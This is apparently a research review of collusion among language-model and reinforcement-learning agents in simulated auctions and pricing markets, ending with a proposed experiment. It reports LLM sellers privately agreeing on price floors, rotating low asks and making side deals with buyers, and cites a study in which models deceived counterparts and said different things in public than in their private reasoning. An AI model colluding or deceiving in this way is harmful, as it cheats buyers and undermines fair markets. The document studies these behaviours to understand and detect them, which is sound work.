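*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, covers more models. In each game, three buyers and three sellers with private limits submitted sealed offers for eight rounds and traded at the midpoint. Agents could see past trades but not current offers. They could send private messages to anyone, and the prompt contained no hint about what to discuss.

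Sellers often used the messages to propose a minimum ask. In one game, DeepSeek R1 suggested $70 to protect profits. Some sellers also proposed taking turns at the lowest ask. Turns matter even when every seller makes a sale, because the seller with the lowest ask trades with the highest bidder. If two buyers bid $93 and $75 and two sellers ask $70 and $71, the seller who asks $70 receives $81.50 and the other receives $73. In one game, GPT-4o and another seller agreed to alternate between $70 and $71 so that each would get the higher bidder every second round.

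OpenAI's o3 read the logs and gave each game an "illegality score" out of 10. The share of games with a score of at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. It was 71% for DeepSeek R1, 62% for o4-mini, 39% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 36% for Claude Opus 4 and 23% for GPT-4o. o3 was also one of the models tested, and its own share was 51%.

These percentages are hard to read as a ranking of the models. Different models evidently traded in the same market, since some games appear in the post as evidence against two models, such as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and an agent with a talkative partner has more opportunity to collude. The prompt also described each agent as purely an execution algorithm and left risk checks to another system, which may have made the agents less cautious than they would be in another role.

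The score also groups together arrangements that affect the price differently. In some games, sellers couldn't message other sellers, so they made deals with buyers. Claude Opus 4 asked 40 while a buyer bid 64, and the two traded at 52, an arrangement they confirmed six times. The low ask and high bid put them ahead of their rivals in the queue. This undermines the auction, but the buyer and seller are not a price-fixing ring. The scorer gave a 9 both to this deal and to DeepSeek V3's deal with a buyer to trade below the rival sellers' minimum price.

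### From agreeing to profiting

A price floor harms buyers only if sellers keep to it and it raises the price. The forum study's evidence comes mostly from the agents' own messages, in games chosen to illustrate collusion. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that the sellers had pushed prices from 66 to 83. In another, Claude Opus 4, with a cost of 6, celebrated four trades at 70 or more. Elsewhere, sellers complained about a rival's aggressive pricing or asked for "firmer commitment" to a floor, which suggests that some sellers had not kept to the plan.

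A price of 70 may be competitive even when the seller's cost is 6. With equal numbers of buyers and sellers, the range of competitive prices can be very wide if every buyer's limit is well above every seller's cost. Measuring the effect of chat would require rerunning the auctions with the same limits but no chat, and the published figures include no such comparison.

Messages also don't reliably predict what their senders will do. In *Do Language Models Deceive?*, a study of simulated art auctions, models classified their own tactics as deceptive in 44% of competitive interactions, and their public statements differed from their private reasoning. Logging each seller's announcements and actions would show how often sellers keep their word. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes a planned experiment of this kind, in which sellers first announce whether they will describe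 their goods truthfully.

Agents may also make agreements without threatening to punish anyone who breaks them. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), agents trained with reinforcement learning often proposed acting together, but their messages never contained words such as "punish" or "retaliate".

The effect of chat also depends on who can talk to whom. Chat among sellers seems to have reduced trade in Agrawal and colleagues' market, whereas *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that chat between a buyer and a seller with private information slightly increased it. Pairs that could exchange only structured offers reached agreement 96.4% of the time, slightly less often than pairs that could chat.

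### Newer models in double auctions without chat

Sellers' messages and high prices would be stronger evidence of collusion if language models reached the competitive price when they didn't collude. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak et al., 2026) tested this by repeating Vernon Smith's 1962 experiment with newer models and no chat. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers had limit prices from $0.75 to $3.25, so the competitive outcome was six trades at $2.00. Each model traded in ten runs of five rounds. The table shows the fifth round.

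| Traders | Trades | Average price | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith) | 6 | $2.03 | Not given |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 72% |

Only the smallest model moved steadily towards the competitive outcome. GPT-5.4 agents improved their offers one cent at a time and rarely accepted the other side's price. As a result, many rounds ended before worthwhile trades took place.

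Struski and colleagues apply their results to Agrawal's study, which counts one-cent reductions in asks as possible signals between sellers. In their own markets, such reductions were the normal way to improve an offer. They also argue that a price above the competitive level can't show collusion if traders fail to reach that level even without colluding. This objection weakens the use of $90 as a benchmark, but it applies less to the comparison between sessions with and without chat, since the same model traded in both.

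Market rules also make a large difference. In Chupilkin's market, Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 100% of the possible gains with sealed bids but only 35% in a continuous double auction, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 64% with sealed bids and 81% in the double auction. Averaged over four models, sellers received more than half of the gains in both formats, even though this market also had no chat. Sellers receiving most of the gains is therefore weak evidence of an agreement between them.

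### When sellers use different models

Firms that buy their software from different suppliers may find it harder to collude. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this with four sellers that set prices for 200 rounds without exchanging messages. Each seller ran on the cheapest model from one of four providers. Lee measured the share of the extra profit from monopoly pricing that the sellers captured, where 0% means competitive profits.

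| Sellers | Share of extra monopoly profit |
|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% |
| Four GPT | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% |
| One of each | 2% |

The GPT sellers' profits were low because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. Mixing models had no consistent effect. Lee finds that it raised profits when the group included Gemini, which started at the highest price, and lowered them when all four models were present. But none of the differences between mixed and single-model groups is statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

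In the mixed groups, Gemini helped keep prices high but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, because its rivals charged a few cents less. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude responded to a new undercut by lowering their own price only about a fifth of the time. High prices could persist with little punishment, probably because nobody undercut them by much.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers in other ways. Most of their agents used a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1. The prompt told patient agents to value the next round's profit at 95% of current profit, and shortsighted agents to ignore future profit. Agents normally saw their rival's past prices but could not send messages. With two sellers, the competitive price was $1.47.

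| Two sellers | Average price | Above competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | $1.80 | 22% |
| Both shortsighted | $1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one shortsighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, one without the rival's prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Patient agent and a trained Q-learner | $1.51 | 2% |
| Patient agent and a Q-learner still learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| Patient agents of different sizes | $1.78 | 21% |

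Keppo and colleagues explain the first two kinds of difference with the theory of repeated games. A shortsighted seller gives little weight to later profits, and a seller that can't see its rival's prices can't reliably punish undercutting. The problem with the Q-learners was different, because their prices kept jumping whatever the language model did to steady the market. A difference in model size only slowed the process, so that prices took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195. The larger model led, and the smaller one learned to follow.

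Keppo and colleagues also report that more sellers made collusion harder. The average price was 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. However, these percentages all use the competitive price for two sellers, which is too high for larger markets. Lee uses the same demand formula and gives a competitive price of $1.33 for four sellers. The four-seller price of $1.63 is about 23% above that, much the same gap as with two sellers. For five sellers, the formula gives a competitive price of $1.31 and a gap of about 15%. Prices also took longer to settle with more sellers, and with five they never settled within 1,000 rounds.

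High prices can also fall without returning to the competitive level. When Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the tests with GPT-5-mini, two patient sellers charged 57% more than the competitive price. Making one of them shortsighted reduced this markup to 36%, and hiding the rival's prices from one of them reduced it to 42%. Both reduced markups were still higher than the 22% for two patient DeepSeek sellers.

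A simple instruction to avoid collusion had a much larger effect. With it, two patient GPT-5-mini sellers charged about $1.04, barely more than their cost of $1.00 and well below the competitive price. Lee describes a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. Their sellers chose quantities instead of prices, and only some ran on GPT-5-mini, so the market or the models may explain the different result as much as the wording does. The sellers could not talk to each other in either experiment.

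## Agents trained by reinforcement while they can send messages

An untrained reinforcement learner has to learn what messages to send and how to respond to them while it is also learning what to bid, whereas a language model can write a meaningful message from the first round. No published experiment appears to have trained rival bidders with private limits both with and without a message channel and compared the results. The closest evidence, from signalling and pricing games, shows that learned messages can become informative, but not that trained rivals use them to collude.

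### Messages as actions and observations

Suppose each of two bidders can send A or B before every auction. The message is an extra action for the sender, which learns its value from the gains that follow, and an extra observation for the receiver, which can learn a different bid for each message. Without the channel, a Q-learner with eight possible bids and no memory keeps eight estimates, one for each bid. With the channel, it needs eight for each of the two messages it might receive and two for the messages it can send, or 18 in total. If its limit changes from round to round, it needs a full set of these estimates for every possible limit.

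The first messages are random, so the receiver gains nothing by responding to them. As long as the receiver ignores them, the sender earns the same whichever message it sends. Economists call this babbling, and it is always an equilibrium.

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) separates two requirements for communication. In positive signalling, the message depends on what the sender has observed or is about to do. In positive listening, the receiver acts differently because of the message. Agents sometimes learn to signal when no other agent listens, as *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) points out. For example, a bidder might send A whenever its limit is 7 while its rival ignores the message. Both definitions are loose. A receiver with random estimates would meet the second by accident, because it would bid differently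 after A and B.

A bidder whose limit is always 7 has no changes in its limit to report, but it could use messages to announce a bid or whose turn it is to win. If the limit is redrawn every round, the bidder could also report the new limit, though it would often gain by lying.

In early experiments, self-interested learners did not benefit from nonbinding messages. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), agents learned to divide goods while exchanging both nonbinding messages and binding proposals. Agents that maximized only their own reward learned to negotiate through the proposals, but the messages helped only agents trained to value each other's reward. A survey, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), reports that nonbinding messages also failed in other games where agents' interests partly conflict. Bids in an auction are binding, so learners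 may find it easier to signal with low bids than with messages.

### How an informative language can emerge

In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) studied a Q-learning sender whose receiver always knows the sender's current messaging rule and so doesn't have to learn. The sender sees a state *x*, one of *K* evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1, and sends one of *K* messages. The receiver then picks a number *y* and loses (*y* − *x*)². The sender loses (*y* − *x* − *b*)², so its loss is smallest when *y* exceeds *x* by *b*. The receiver picks the average of the states in which the sender would send the message it received.

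When *b* is 0, the sender and receiver want the same thing, and babbling is unstable. Suppose every message is equally likely in every state, so the receiver always picks 0.5. By chance, the sender begins to use one message slightly more often when the state is 0.8, and the receiver answers that message with 0.51. Sending it now lowers the sender's loss from 0.09 to 0.084 when the state is 0.8, but raises it to 0.096 when the state is 0.2. The sender therefore learns to use the message more in high states and less in low ones, which raises the receiver's answer further.

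Calvano and colleagues prove that if learning settles in this case, communication brings at least a certain share of its maximum benefit. This lower bound is 98% with 21 states and approaches 100% as the number of states grows. In 1,000 simulations that began with babbling, the final share was between 98.0% and 99.5%.

Even simulations that began with a perfectly informative language ended slightly below 100%. Because the sender experiments at random, the receiver does not fully rely on any message. After a message that means 0.2, for example, it picks a number slightly closer to 0.5. The sender learns to exaggerate in response, and the most extreme states end up sharing messages. When the sender's randomness decreased very slowly, the sender nearly always reached the perfect language.

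If the sender is biased, its messages are predicted to be much less informative in equilibrium. When *b* is 0.1 and the range of states is continuous, the messages in the best equilibrium reveal only whether the state is below or above 0.3. When the state is exactly 0.3, the sender wants the receiver to pick 0.4, which is halfway between the receiver's two possible choices, 0.15 and 0.65, so the sender is indifferent between the two messages.

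The Q-learner never settles on this or any other equilibrium once the bias is more than half the distance between neighbouring states. In the simulations, it used the same message for a range of high states. In states below that range, it kept learning to use the message of a slightly higher state. Eventually it sent the lowest state's message only in random experiments, so the receiver came to treat that message as a sign of an average state. The Q-learner then began using it for states near the middle, and the cycle continued. At any moment, though, the messages distinguished most of the lower states, and both players did better on average than in the best equilibrium.

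This depends on the receiver keeping up with the changes. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a slower receiver would get less information, and that communication might even break down into babbling. They cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which both sides learned and still communicated a great deal.

Like a repeated auction, the game has private information, free messages and partly conflicting interests. But only one side has private information, and the two sides don't compete for anything. The sender also wants different responses in different states, which gives its messages their meaning. A bidder wants its rival to bid low whatever its own limit is, so it would always send whichever message had that effect, and the message would reveal nothing about its limit. To prevent this, learners would have to discover something like a bidding ring's rule that a bidder who claims a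 high limit gives up future turns to win.

### Persistent partners and an unused channel

In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) varied three things in a pricing game with two sellers per market: whether agents kept the same partner or got a random one after every episode, whether they saw their rival's past prices, and whether they could send a short text each round. Episodes lasted 50 rounds on average. Each of the eight combinations had five runs of 8,000 rounds, for 40 runs in total.

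Each agent combined a small language model, which wrote the messages, with a Q-learning table, which in effect set the price. The researchers added the table because the language model never learned to collude by itself. They had trained the model by policy gradient, which makes actions more likely if higher profits follow them.

To test for collusion, they froze the agents at regular intervals and let a pair play for 40 rounds. They then forced one seller to charge four price steps less than its rival, and compared the next 25 rounds with those of an undisturbed copy. They called the result collusive only if it met three conditions:

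1. From at least half of the starting points, the rival cut its price and then reversed at least half of the cut.
2. The sellers earned more than 60% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring.
3. The two sellers' shares of that extra profit differed by less than 30 percentage points.

The table compares the learners when they could see their rival's prices but could not send messages.

| Learner | Extra monopoly profit, same partner | Extra monopoly profit, changing partners | Collusive results |
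|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, policy gradient | 18% | 11% | 0 of 48 |
| Q-learning table | 66% | 37% | 17% and 7% |
| Both combined | 67% | 47% | 23% and 17% |

The language model trained for half as long as the others, but the learning rule seems to matter more than the model. In a simplified version without a language model, policy gradient produced no collusion at any of 265 tested points, while Q-learning produced collusion on the same table. Policy gradient could sometimes maintain collusion that the researchers had installed, so it mainly had difficulty finding collusion.

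*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that some neural-network learners reached collusive strategies faster than Q-learning, though only in a subset of runs. Whether learners collude also depends on the market. Bichler and colleagues tested pairs of standard learners in a game where the seller with the lowest price serves every customer, much as in a procurement auction with known costs. After ten million rounds, 20 of the 21 pairings without an upper-confidence-bound learner had reached the competitive price range. When two upper-confidence-bound learners were paired, prices stayed near the maximum.

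The three-part test probably overstates punishment, because a seller that only maximizes its current profit also lowers its price when its rival does. Arslan and colleagues estimate that this reaction usually accounts for a third to a half of the measured response when the seller can see its rival's cut.

The evidence on the effect of messages comes from the combined agents, because all 48 results for the language model alone come from runs without a channel. The table shows the combined agents' share of the extra monopoly profit, averaged over training.

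| Partner and rival's prices | No channel | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| Same partner, prices visible | 67% | 70% |
| Changing partners, prices visible | 47% | 40% |
| Same partner, prices hidden | 53% | 52% |
| Changing partners, prices hidden | 26% | 21% |

The message channel made little difference on average, but the experiment doesn't show what a working channel would do, because these agents never really communicated. In a check on one set of runs, the sender wrote the same sentence whatever was happening in the market, so there was no positive signalling. Listening could not have changed the price on which the agents settled either, because the price table did not take messages as input and the language model had too little influence to override it.

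Keeping the same partner raised the share of extra profit by 27 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 20 to 35). It also raised profits when agents could not see their rival's prices and so could not punish a cut. With hidden prices and a permanent partner, a forced price cut was immediately profitable and went unanswered from 80% of the starting points. One possible explanation is that learners who keep meeting come to overvalue high prices together, but tests of this idea gave mixed results. An experiment on messages would have to keep the pairing of bidders constant, because otherwise researchers could mistake this effect for an effect of communication.

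Showing or hiding prices resembles using different disclosure rules in an auction. But all sellers have the same cost, and the seller with the higher price still makes some sales, whereas the loser of a first-price auction gets nothing.

### High prices with and without punishment

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu asked whether trained language models learn to punish a rival that undercuts them or learn only to charge high prices. They used much the same pricing game, but without messages. They trained their main model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, on groups of eight simulated sessions, making a price more likely if it earned more than the group average. The training credited each price with later profits as well as immediate ones, since an agent could not otherwise learn that punishment is profitable.

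The agents trained against one of three rivals. The first was a copy of the agent. The second always played tit-for-tat, copying the agent's last price. The third often undercut the monopoly price by 10% to 25%, but stopped for ten rounds if the agent started a costly price war.

After training, Tran and Yu paired each agent with a copy of itself and forced one copy to cut its price by 10% for one round. They compared the result with the same market run without the cut, using the same random draws. The table shows the first run of each kind, with gains in units of one round's competitive profit.

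| Trained against | Price with a copy of itself | Response to the cut | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Close to competitive | None | Not given |
| Tit-for-tat | Twice the cost | None | +0.39 |
| The cheating rival | Twice the cost | Matches the cut in full | −0.18 |

Agents trained against copies of themselves learned to add a fixed amount to their cost and ignore the rival. Those trained against tit-for-tat learned that undercutting was unprofitable, but not how to make it unprofitable for a rival. Only agents trained against the cheating rival responded to price cuts, because matching them had been profitable during training. The last two kinds of agent earned nearly the same profits when playing against their own copies, so an observer could not tell them apart from prices and profits alone.

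Even the agents that matched price cuts enforced high prices weakly. Copies did so in only four of nine runs, and cuts of up to 5% were usually profitable even when the rival matched them. None of the agents learned the price war that would have deterred the cheating rival, although it would have been profitable. Each of the nine agents tried it only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to cheating. When Tran and Yu replaced one response in ten with a price war, the agents learned it in all four runs, but only one pair of copies then made a 10% cut unprofitable. Q-learners that tried every price learned the price war in 49 of 50 runs, with about thirty times as much experience.

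A useful code of messages could be just as hard to discover, because neither bidder benefits until one uses it and the other responds. The study's only test of messages used untrained models in a separate trading game, and it produced no punishment. The pricing game also lacks private limits, since both sellers have the same known cost.

### Trained negotiators are not rival bidders

Several recent projects combine reinforcement learning, private limit prices and messages, but in bargaining between a buyer and a seller rather than in auctions. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) trains models against a fixed opponent. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains a buyer to get a better price from a language-model seller. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) adds a search among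 several trading partners.

These agents learn to persuade the other side of a trade, whereas two rival bidders would have to learn to keep their bids low together at the seller's expense. Agrawal and colleagues compared rivals with and without a communication channel, but they did not train their language models. Banchio and Skrzypacz trained rival bidders who could not exchange messages.

### An experiment that would answer the question

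The running example, a first-price auction with limits of 7 and 5 and whole-number bids, would be a suitable starting point. A second version could redraw each limit every round, so that the bidders have something new to report. Both versions should include Q-learners and policy-gradient learners that remember the last round's bids, since a bidder without memory could not punish a rival for an earlier bid.

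Prices in the baseline must be high enough to be able to fall, so the bidders should be told the lowest bid that would have won. With that feedback, Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learners bid close to the competitive level.

Each set of limits and starting estimates would go through three training conditions:

- **No channel.** The bidders see only past bids and their own results.
- **Working channel.** Each bidder sends one of four messages before bidding, and its rival receives it.
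- **Scrambled channel.** The bidders also send messages, but each receives a random one that has nothing to do with its rival.

The scrambled channel is needed because messages give a learner more estimates to make, which could change its bids even if the agents communicate nothing. If prices fall by the same amount with the working and scrambled channels, the content of the messages did not cause the drop.

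After training, the researchers would freeze the bidders' policies and check whether messages predict the sender's limit or next bid. They would then replace individual messages and see whether the receiver's bid changes. Muting the channel would show whether low prices still depend on it. If prices stay low without messages, the channel may have helped the bidders reach an arrangement that they can maintain through bids alone.

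**Deviation tests.** A test should check whether a deviation pays and also compare the other bidder's response with a best reply, as Arslan and colleagues did, because a deviation can lose money even when nobody is punishing it. Suppose both bidders have settled on 1, and the researchers make the stronger one bid 2 for one round. It gains 5 instead of an average of 3. If the weaker bidder then makes its best reply to a bid of 2, it bids 3. The stronger bidder, back at 1, loses that round and forgoes an average gain of 3. Ignoring discounting, the deviation has lowered its total profit by 1, although the weaker bidder wasn't trying to punish it. A bid of 4 would be better evidence of punishment, because the weaker bidder gives up profit to make it.

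*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), an audit of 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers, uses two further controls that would help here. It applies the same deviation test to pairs with random estimates, which shows how often apparent punishment occurs by chance. It also matches sellers with strangers from other runs. Bidders that developed a private code should do worse with a stranger. But Arslan and colleagues found that learners can lose profit with strangers even if they trained with changing partners, so the loss would have to be compared with that of bidders trained without a channel.

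The experiment would need many runs. With five sets of runs, Arslan and colleagues had only about an even chance of detecting the smallest effect on punishment that they considered important. Simple Q-learners take so little compute that hundreds of runs are feasible.

A last test would check whether a bidder can earn more by lying in its messages. The researchers would hold one bidder's strategy fixed and train a new bidder against it, letting the new one send any message. If the new bidder learns to claim a false limit or an extra turn and earns more than the bidder it replaced, the original pair was not in a learning equilibrium, however low its prices were.
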